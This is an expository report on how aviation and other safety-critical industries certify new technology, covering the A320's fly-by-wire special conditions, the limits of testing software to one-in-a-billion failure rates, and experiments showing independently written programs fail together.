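# Safety certification and new technology in aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and the comparison with AI training

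## What safety certification does and why new technology unsettles it

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or by the maker, that a design meets the safety rules that apply to it. Airliners, nuclear power stations and cars all go through some version of it. The rules mostly record what engineers learned from earlier designs, so they fit badly when a design works in a new way, such as a computer between the pilot's stick and the wing, software that decides when to shut down a reactor, or a program trained on examples to detect pedestrians in camera images. AI developers may face a similar difficulty when they change their training methods so much that it is unclear whether earlier safety methods still work, which is why this report compares them with the older industries.

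Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, treats every form of certification as examining an argument. The applicant claims that the system is safe enough, offers evidence, and must show why the evidence supports the claim in all the circumstances the system will meet, including when its own parts fail. For example, engineers can add equipment that automatically detects and smothers a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold, but they must then ask how that equipment could fail and what new dangers it brings.

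The safety claim always has conditions. No system is dependable in every respect, and the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, states some of its conditions in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers. The claim covers an aeroplane that the maker builds to the approved design and that airlines fly and maintain by approved procedures.

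### Who makes the finding

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A public authority | Before the maker sells any unit | Airliners; cars in Europe |
| Self-certification | The maker | Before sale, with checks by the regulator only afterwards | Cars in the United States |
| Safety case | The applicant writes a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a regulator or assessor judges it | Usually before operation | Nuclear plants in Britain |

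Type approval and self-certification determine who decides whether a product is safe, and when. A safety case is a written explanation of why the product is considered safe, so an authority can ask for one before granting approval.

In aviation, type approval is called type certification. When a manufacturer brings the FAA a new model, the two first establish the certification basis, the list of regulations that apply. If the design has a feature that the regulations did not foresee, the FAA adds a special condition, a rule for that one design. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. The FAA certifies only whole aircraft and engines, so software gets no certificate of its own. Engineers employed by the manufacturer and approved by the FAA do much of the checking. This looks like a conflict of interest, but Rushby points out that these engineers may know the system better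 than an outsider would, and that there are more of them.

Makers of aircraft software mostly work to published standards instead of writing a safety case. Standards hold much collective experience and set a solid minimum. They also change slowly, and the committees that write them seldom record why each requirement is there, which causes trouble when a new technique arrives. DO-178B, the aviation software guidelines that applied from 1992, calls for demanding tests of the branches in the code of the most critical programs, but allows another method if it meets the intent of the requirement. Rushby finds three plausible intents: to test the code thoroughly, to force engineers to write very detailed requirements, and to expose code that can never run. A new method might test the code thoroughly but lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

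A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe, but it depends more heavily on the people who write and review it. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Some evidence is about the product itself, such as test results, analysis of the design, mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a record of years in service. Other evidence is about the process that made it, such as the developers' qualifications, the coding rules they followed, their reviews, and the documents that trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test.

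For simple equipment, engineers can get enough product evidence by testing every function and inspecting the parts. The FAA explains in its 2024 guidance that this doesn't work for integrated systems, because either nobody can determine all the states the system might enter or the number of tests is impractically large. For these systems, the agency accepts "development assurance", a planned set of activities meant to give confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The activities are more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

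Service records have a different weakness in that they don't help with technology unlike anything already in service. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the predecessor of the 2024 document, lets applicants rely on experience with similar equipment that the agency has already approved. An applicant with such new technology has no similar equipment to cite, so it loses the evidence that is easiest to get when the regulator would most like to have it.

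### The one-in-a-billion target

American and European rules for large aeroplanes require more severe failures to be less likely. A catastrophic failure, which the FAA defined in 1988 as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable". This means so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, with a probability on the order of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) or less per flight hour. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, regardless of that failure's calculated probability.

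The number is older than the 1988 circular. It already stands in the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), and the agency's own history, in an appendix to the FAA guidance of 2024, traces it to the British authorities who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from aircraft systems. That left a budget of one in ten million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard against a single total proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

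$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

Rushby reaches the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten dangerous failure conditions, a rate of one in a billion per hour for each condition means that none should occur in the life of the fleet.

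Both routes depend on the same round-number guess of a hundred conditions, and neither starts from anything an engineer could measure on a particular design. The FAA calls the values an aid to judgement, says they are not accident-rate goals, and will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In its 1988 account, the FAA says the numbers came into use partly because engineers had trouble assessing complex designs and new technology by the older methods. The target was therefore partly a response to new technology, and a generation later software made it hard to apply.

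### Why testing cannot show it

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If testers run it for $T$ hours and see no failure, they cannot conclude that $\lambda$ is zero, but they can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. By the usual 95% convention, that means every rate at which a clean run had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

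$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

$T$ must be about 3 billion hours to bring the bound down to one in a billion per hour. That is some 340,000 years of continuous operation for one unit. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would still need 10,000 years without a failure or a design change.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that software can have a failure rate even though a program does not wear out, because its inputs vary. If each input has the same small chance $p$ of hitting a fault, and $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is $1-(1-p)^{Kt}$, which is very nearly $1-e^{-Ktp}$. This is the constant-rate model again, with $\lambda = Kp$.

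They then worked out the test time for a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait on average about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Debugging does not avoid the need for very long tests. A reliability growth model uses the record of past failures and repairs to project how reliable a program will be after the next repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). For five other programs, finding the last bug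 needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns from testing shrink. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In the test record of one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long test run can give confidence that it did not.

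A reactor's emergency shutdown system is an exception. It sits idle until something goes wrong, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on this probability of about $3/n$ after $n$ demands without a failure. Meeting a target of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is laborious but possible, provided that they resemble the real ones. The exception does not extend to flight control software, because it handles ten or more inputs every second and has a far stricter target.

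### Random failures and design faults

Hardware engineers arrived at failure rates of one in a billion by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant components, because laboratory tests could not demonstrate rates that low for hardware either. Downer (2009) gives the standard calculation in *When Failure is an Option*. If one component has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, two that can each do the whole job have a chance of $0.0001^2$, or one in a hundred million, of both failing.

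The multiplication is valid only if the components fail independently. In the years before 1982, the most common mistake the FAA found in manufacturers' calculations was multiplying the probabilities of events that were not independent. When several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason, it is called a common-cause failure, and it can disable every backup, however many there are. In June 1982, a British Airways 747 lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The crew restarted them at a lower altitude. Downer recounts that before this incident, the industry thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that pilots learned to interpret the signs of one as faulty instruments.

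Redundancy works well against random hardware failure if engineers keep the parts separate, because two parts will rarely wear out, crack or suffer electrical interference in the same hour. But a design fault is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the triggering circumstances arise. This happened on the maiden flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, in 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down, and its identical backup shut down for the same reason.

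All software failures are of this kind. An obvious remedy is design diversity, which means building the redundant parts differently. In N-version programming, for example, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. To claim one in a billion on that basis, an engineer has to assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered this assumption unjustified, partly because experiments had found separately written programs failing on the same inputs. Going back to hardware does not help much either. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a purely hardware system of the same complexity may be just as hard to validate, because the usual reliability calculations for hardware leave out design faults.

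### What regulators accept instead

In 1982, before either 1993 paper appeared, the FAA stated that neither it nor the industry had a valid method for calculating the probability of design errors, and it told manufacturers to follow the software guidelines of RTCA, an industry body. The FAA made the same point in the 1988 circular, explaining that the numerical methods do not apply directly to software because it is not feasible to assess how many errors remain in a finished program. An airliner's certificate thus rests on a calculation for random hardware failures and, for software, on evidence that the makers worked carefully and the judgement of the people who review it.

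Littlewood and Strigini concluded that process evidence, such as a record of good engineering practice, cannot show that a system dependent on complex software meets the one-in-a-billion level, even when combined with testing and modelling. They think software should have to meet numerical requirements when engineers treat every other risk numerically. Rushby notes that the guidelines require more evidence of correctness where failure would be worse, and asks how more evidence of correctness translates into a lower rate of failure.

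Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that standards will therefore omit such measurement, and that a maker who merely follows the standard will miss a chance to reduce risk. His argument seems right within its limits, and the arithmetic for shutdown systems supports it, but it does not make the aviation target measurable. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role, since much of the uncertainty comes from what the experts do not know. Judgement may work well where designs change slowly and investigators study every accident, as in aviation, but experts have less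 evidence about a new technology.

### Lag, and two terms from driving

Three dates make it possible to compare how different industries coped with a new technology:

- First service use is when the technology begins to do its job in ordinary operation, with the public exposed to it.
- First case-specific approval is when an authority accepts it in one particular design, for example through a special condition or a reactor licence.
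- First general rule is when a regulator or standards body publishes a rule or standard written for the technology, open to any later applicant.

Lag is the time from a technology's first use in service to the first general rule covering it. Regulators may have checked a technology thoroughly even when the lag is long, because case-specific approvals can be very demanding. Type approval requires such an approval before service, while self-certification can leave a technology on the road for years without one.

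Two terms from automated driving come up repeatedly. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds and weather, or airspace for aircraft) in which the designers intend an automated system to work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a human could. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, it drives by itself within its operational design domain but may prompt the human to take over. At level 4, it doesn't need a human to take over within that domain.

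## Certifying the Airbus A320's fly-by-wire controls, 1984 to 1988

The Airbus A320, a twin-engine airliner with 120 to 179 seats, entered service in early 1988. Its pilots steer mainly through digital computers, but the authorities had to approve it under rules written for aircraft with cables and control columns.

On older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys carry the pilot's movements to hydraulic actuators, which move the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals replace these mechanical links. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes how the French manufacturer Aerospatiale, where all three worked, introduced fly-by-wire in stages. Concorde had an analogue system that moved each surface in proportion to the stick, with a mechanical back-up for pitch, roll and yaw. In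 the early 1980s, digital computers took over the Airbus A310's flaps, slats and spoilers, surfaces that a crew can manage without. On the A320, they also controlled the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. A chart in *La certification, ou comment faire confiance au logiciel pour l'avionique critique* (Ladier, 2008) lists the software on board at about 23 kilobytes for the A300B of 1974, 2 megabytes for the A310 and 4 megabytes for the A320.

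The computers also change what the stick does. When an A320 pilot pulls back on the sidestick, a small lever beside the seat, this requests a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g) rather than setting the position of the elevators. Moving the stick sideways requests a rate of roll. The computers compare the request with the sensor readings and move the control surfaces until the two match.

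Since every request passes through the computers, they can also limit it, which is called flight envelope protection. In normal operation, the A320's computers keep the load factor below 2.5 g, the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and the bank angle within 65 degrees. They also limit speed and the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing at too steep an angle stalls and loses lift. Briere and his co-authors think the main advantage is that a pilot can react to an emergency without hesitating, knowing that the manoeuvre itself will not endanger the aircraft.

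### Where the old rules did not fit

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) for the A320 and *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 both explain why the agency could not simply apply the existing rules.

| Subject | What the rule took for granted | What was different about the A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Emergency power matters for a short time; the rule spoke of at least five minutes | The flight controls need electricity until landing |
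| Pilot's strength | The pilot moves a wheel or column | The pilot moves a sidestick with one hand |
| Speed stability | The pilot must keep pulling to fly slower than the trimmed speed, and so feels a change of speed | The stick requests a load factor, so the force on it is no guide to speed |
| Stalling | Test pilots can stall the aircraft and measure its speed | The computers prevent the stall |
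| Diving | The aircraft can stay in a shallow dive for 20 seconds | High-speed protection starts the recovery sooner |
| Lightning | It threatens the structure and the fuel | It can also upset the computers |

The FAA had to rewrite many rules because they set a minimum speed as a multiple of the stalling speed. Test pilots had traditionally defined this as the lowest speed they reached in a stall, but an A320 with working stall protection never gets that slow. The FAA instead used the speed at which the wing produces its greatest lift, corrected to a load factor of 1 g. This speed is slightly higher than the traditional one, so the agency multiplied most of the old margins by about 0.94 to compensate. For example, a rule that had required 1.2 times the old stalling speed now required 1.13 times the new one ($1.2 \times 0.94 \approx 1.13$). The structural rules kept the old definition, so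 Airbus had to switch the protection off during flight tests to show compliance.

### How the controls work

Five computers control pitch and roll. Two are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). All five run at once, and any one of them is enough to fly the aircraft safely. Each contains two channels with separate processors, memories, power supplies and software. A fault in one computer should be caught as follows:

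1. The control channel works out where a surface should go and commands the actuator.
2. The monitor channel makes its own calculation and compares it with the command and with the surface's actual position.
3. If the difference exceeds a set threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer's outputs.
4. The computer next in priority takes over almost immediately.

The threshold is a compromise between disconnecting healthy computers over small sensor errors and letting real errors reach the control surfaces. Briere and colleagues therefore had to assess how errors too small to detect would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure.

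The paired channels stop a faulty computer from moving a control surface the wrong way. They do not help if all five computers shut down for the same reason, so Airbus also used design diversity. Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around one type of microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around another. The two types of computer have different functional specifications, and only one runs the more elaborate control laws. Each channel of each type has its own program, making four programs in all. Experiments in the 1980s tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Briere and colleagues call the diversity an additional precaution and say that it did not reduce the effort they put into software quality.

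The diversity has been useful in service, though the fault was in the hardware in the one A320 case that Airbus engineers report. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes a flight that lost both ELACs after the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. One batch of the computers contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. The SECs kept running despite this common-cause failure.

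The computers need electricity and the actuators need hydraulic pressure. Three separate hydraulic systems supply the pressure, and any one is enough to control the aircraft. Engine-driven pumps pressurise two of them and an electric pump the third. If the aircraft loses normal electrical power, a ram air turbine (a small windmill) drops into the airstream and pressurises the third system, which also drives an emergency generator. Batteries power the flight controls for the roughly seven seconds this takes.

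If the computers stop altogether, the pilots still have mechanical connections to the rudder and to the tailplane trim, which tilts the horizontal tail to raise or lower the nose. Turning the rudder also rolls the aircraft, so together they give the pilots some control in every direction. Making an aircraft less stable can reduce its drag, but the designers estimated that going beyond a certain limit would bring no significant gain. So they could keep the A320 stable enough to fly on the mechanical back-up without computer corrections.

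### From the application to the special conditions

Airbus applied to the French authority and the FAA for type certification on 7 February 1984. Under a 1973 agreement, the FAA could accept French findings and add only the requirements needed to reach the level of safety in American rules. The French authority wrote its own special conditions, and the FAA adapted one of them, on dive speed, from a French text of April 1986.

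The FAA published its proposals in October 1987. That month Holt, the agency's contact for the project, counted about 25 special conditions for the A320 in *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's* (1987) and expected them to become the baseline for later fly-by-wire aircraft. In February 1988, the German, British and Dutch authorities joined France in certifying the aircraft, and it entered service within weeks.

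The American conditions, grouped under eight headings, took effect on 15 December 1988, the day the FAA planned to certify the A320. The agency normally waits 30 days after publication before conditions take effect, but it waived the delay. The final text therefore came too late to influence the basic design, although Airbus already knew the French conditions and the American draft.

The FAA did change its requirements for the flight recorder. A commenter who had observed the investigation of a fatal A320 crash at Habsheim, France, that summer asked the FAA to make the recorder store more data. The FAA said it was very reluctant to accept late changes, but it agreed to nearly all of the requested ones because investigators had already had to study an accident.

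### What the FAA required

Airbus had to show that the A320 could fly and land safely after losing its normal electrical generators at the worst moment, at night and in cloud. The aircraft had to be able to restart its engines, fly in cloud for 30 minutes, and then continue in clear weather for as long as its maximum flight duration. The most urgently needed power had to stay on without any action by the crew.

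The condition on signal integrity covered anything that might corrupt a command between the stick and the actuator, such as radio interference, power fluctuations, fire and engine debris. Airbus had to show either that nothing could alter the signals unintentionally or that the altered signals would leave the aircraft stable and controllable. The standard test for radio interference was a field of 200 volts per metre with no shielding from the fuselage. Several commenters asked for 100, but the FAA kept 200 because of a study of existing transmitters and the close integration of the A320's electronic systems. It also ruled out relying on the pilot to restore a critical system after an upset.

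Flight envelope protection had to come on smoothly and leave the pilot enough room to manoeuvre. The load factor limit had to be at least 2.5 g with the flaps up, and the roll limiter had to allow banks of up to 65 degrees. If the aircraft left the protected range, the system was not allowed to hinder its recovery. One commenter wanted pilots to be able to override the limits. The FAA refused because it considered the limits wide enough for safe manoeuvring and because the system dropped them after certain failures.

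Several requirements depended on how likely a failure was. A total loss of the electronic controls had to be extremely improbable if it would prevent safe flight and landing. For failures more likely than that, test pilots rated the aircraft's handling as satisfactory, adequate or merely controllable. Handling had to be at least adequate in moderate turbulence after a probable failure, and in light turbulence after an improbable one. The A320 was the first aircraft for which the FAA used such a rating system for failures of the flight controls.

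When the FAA had no performance record for a new technology, it used the older technology's record as the standard. Existing engines lost thrust control about once in 100,000 hours, so the A320's digital engine controls had to be equally reliable. Airbus could use tests, analysis and experience with similar equipment, including military equipment, as evidence.

### A worked example: strength after a system failure

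Structural engineers calculate the limit load, the largest load they expect a part to bear in service, and normally design the part to withstand 1.5 times that. The A320 complicates this because its computers reduce some loads, for example by moving control surfaces to relieve the wing in a gust. If the computers fail, the loads may be larger for the rest of the flight.

The FAA allowed a safety factor between 1.0 and 1.5 after a failure, depending on how probable the failure was. Designing for the full 1.5 after every conceivable failure would add weight to guard against events that may never happen. Suppose a wing fitting could meet a load of 100 units when the load-relief system is not working. The fitting must withstand 150 units if the system fails often, but little more than 100 if it fails very rarely. The FAA exempted failures that Airbus had shown to be extremely improbable.

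The reasoning is that the structure breaks only if two things happen together. If $q$ is the probability that the aircraft is flying with the system failed, and $p(k)$ is the probability that it then meets a load greater than $k$ times the limit load, the risk is roughly

$$q \times p(k).$$

A smaller $q$ allows a larger $p(k)$, and so a smaller safety factor $k$, for the same overall risk.

This makes the strength of the airframe depend on an estimate of how reliable a computer system is. Airbus could calculate failure probabilities for the hardware, but as Briere and colleagues explain, it assessed design faults only qualitatively, so the true value of $q$ might be higher than the calculated one. The FAA dealt with this partly by requiring Airbus to monitor the systems in service. If they turned out less reliable than expected, the remedies could include more maintenance or tighter operating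 limits. Two commenters wanted to delete this requirement, one because monitoring was already standard practice. The agency kept it because existing procedures did not require anyone to report failures of individual components. The FAA was right to keep the requirement, because service records were the only direct check on the estimate.

### The dispute over a mechanical back-up

One commenter worried that the fly-by-wire controls had no back-up and wanted the FAA to require an independent mechanical one. The FAA disagreed that the industry lacked experience with fly-by-wire or could not make it as reliable as mechanical controls, citing its use in military aircraft, the space shuttle, and the flaps, spoilers and brakes of civil aircraft. It added that the A320 had mechanical control of the rudder and tailplane trim, independent of the computers.

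The appeal to experience is weak because military aircraft and the shuttle did not have to meet the safety target for airliners, and the civil examples were secondary controls. The mechanical connections are a better answer, but they are much less than a full second set of controls. In its description of the aircraft, the FAA says only that they could keep it flying "for a period of time" during a short interruption of the electronic controls.

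Another dispute was over the A320's sidesticks, which move separately. Traditional control columns are linked, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. Three commenters objected to the lack of a link. The FAA acknowledged research showing that some form of coupling was highly desirable, but concluded that a design without it was not necessarily unsafe. It required that either pilot be able to correct or override the other safely.

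Airbus later reduced the mechanical back-up further. The A340-600, which entered service in 2002, has a fully electrical rudder control. By the time Traverse and colleagues at Airbus wrote about this change, the company's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and they considered this record to be proof of safety "with margins". The record is good evidence that the commenter was too pessimistic, but it cannot confirm the one-in-a-billion target. Even if no flight control system had failed catastrophically in those hours, the $3/T$ rule would give an upper bound of about $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which is 75 times the target. The hours were also spread across several designs and many versions of the software.

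### Software that met its specification

None of the FAA's eight headings was specifically about software. For software, Airbus followed the strictest level of DO-178A, guidelines that RTCA and its European counterpart had published in 1985. The engineers wrote the specification in a graphical language with exact rules for each symbol, and copied most of it directly into the software specification to avoid translation errors. They tested each module first against its specification and then against its internal structure, covering every branch. Manufacturers and authorities agreed on how much testing was enough, since nobody could test every input.

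None of the comments that the FAA discussed in 1988 criticised DO-178A. The commenter who wanted a mechanical back-up came closest, by doubting that the finished system could be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini did not object to relying on good development practice until 1993. Ladier, who managed software methods at Airbus, compared the logic of the later DO-178B to plumbing. Clean water cannot come out of a dirty pipe, so the authorities ask for guarantees about the pipe. However, a clean pipe does not help if the specification that goes into it is wrong.

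An accident in Warsaw illustrates the problem. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 was approaching the airport as a storm front passed over. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, controllers warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the pilots followed their manual by flying faster than usual. According to the full accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway area about 20 knots above the recommended speed and with a tailwind. Its right wheels touched the wet runway 770 metres from the threshold, and its left wheels touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

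An aircraft must not open its ground spoilers or thrust reversers in flight, so the A320's designers had to specify how the computers would recognise a landing. The spoilers would open only if both main landing gear legs were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would open only if both legs were compressed. When Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its right wheels touched down first, and it travelled 755 metres before the left wheels touched down and the spoilers and reversers began to work. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots and one passenger died.

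The computers worked as their designers had specified, but the specified rule was suited to an ordinary landing, not a fast, light touchdown on one side. Testing the code against the specification would have found no error, and design diversity would not have helped, since every correct version of the rule would have waited for the left wheels. The extra speed, tailwind, standing water and worn tyres also contributed to the overrun by making it harder to stop.

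### Special conditions for the A380

Briere and colleagues describe the usual path for new technology as special conditions first and changes to the general rules later. The 1988 conditions applied only to the A320, and for many of its features the general rules had still not changed by March 2006, when the FAA approved special conditions for the A380. The FAA called these "identical or nearly identical" to those for earlier Airbus models. They again covered sidesticks, stability, envelope protection, radio interference and flight without normal electrical power. A committee of regulators and manufacturers had developed standard requirements, and in some cases the FAA had drafted a proposed rule, but it had not made these requirements final.

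Holt correctly predicted that the A320 conditions would become the baseline, but most of them did not become general rules. The FAA could still update them from one aircraft to the next. For example, experience had shown that pilots of aircraft with neutral speed stability get too little warning when they are slow, close to the ground and low on thrust, so the A380 conditions required the aircraft to make them aware of it. In 2006, 18 years after the A320 entered service, some features still needed special conditions. The software guidelines had been in place three years before the A320 entered service.

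## Do independently written programs fail independently?

N-version programming looked like a way around the limits of testing. Suppose three teams each write a program that fails about once in 100,000 hours, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. If the programs fail independently, and each hour counts as one trial, the chance that at least two fail together is about

$$3 \times (10^{-5})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-10},$$

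which meets the one-in-a-billion target. Testers could also check the individual programs. By the $3/T$ rule, each would need 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred copies could complete in about four months.

Chen and Avizienis proposed the technique in the late 1970s. Some advocates hoped it would also save money, because a vote could make up for less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions a suggestion to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Engineers already used pairs of separately written programs for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and for railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. If the two programs disagreed, the A310's system disconnected itself and the railway's signals turned red.

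### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, asked graduate and final-year students to write a program from a single specification. They received nine programs from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Each program had to check simulated radar data for fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of radar echoes fits inside a circle of a given size, and combine the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

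Another group had already used the problem in an experiment, so Knight and Leveson could rewrite the specification to remove ambiguities. The students worked separately and all wrote in Pascal. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of use, and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

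Individually, the programs did well. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs. Some overlap would happen by chance. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

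$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j).$$

The software blog post Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the expected number as about 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson expressed the difference in standard deviations. With $K = 1{,}255$ joint failures in $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ tests,

$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}} = 100.51.$$

Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

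Programmers who had different teachers still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them, even though the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall.

Voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, groups of three would have failed at a rate of about one per million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

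### How different mistakes cause the same failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some were shared misunderstandings. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor understanding of geometry rather than a flaw in the specification.

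Other joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that some inputs are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution, so two programmers can make mistakes in different places that affect the same input. They also thought minor changes to how the students worked would have done little to reduce these failures. Checking two programs for identical faults is therefore not enough to show that they will fail independently.

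### The advocates' objections

Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had not used N-version programming properly. They criticised the use of a class project, the small number of acceptance tests and the six-page specification. They also cited a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

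Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults when they should have counted joint failures, and had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Knight and Leveson had used the 200 acceptance tests only to select programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. Their specification was short because it let the students choose their own algorithms. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programs had less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included Kelly later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

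Knight and Leveson were right that independently written programs don't fail independently, but the advocates were partly right that a stricter procedure produces better programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight control experiment that followed the advocates' procedure. Seven of the twelve programs had no known faults after one round of acceptance tests, and eleven had none after a second. After the first round, groups of three were on average about 13 times as reliable as single programs. The improvement was no greater than in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but the individual programs had far fewer faults to begin with.

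Bishop uses a calculation to show why the quality of each program matters so much. If each program has a probability $p$ of being free of faults, the chance that at least two out of three are fault-free is $p^2(3-2p)$. At $p = 0.5$ this is also 0.5, so three programs are no safer than one. At $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.97. The calculation does not count the dissimilar faults that voting can also correct, but it means that the technique works best when the programs are already good.

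### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a mathematical explanation. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both of their programs fail on that particular input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

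$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives $(E[\theta])^2$, which omits the variance of $\theta$. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that both programs fail is higher than this product. Keeping the teams apart cannot remove this variance, because the difficulty comes from the problem they are both solving.

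Suppose that 1% of inputs have $\theta = 0.1$ and the rest have $\theta = 0$. Each program fails on average once in 1,000 runs ($0.01 \times 0.1$). If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million runs. Instead, they fail together once in 10,000 runs ($0.01 \times 0.1^2$), a hundred times as often.

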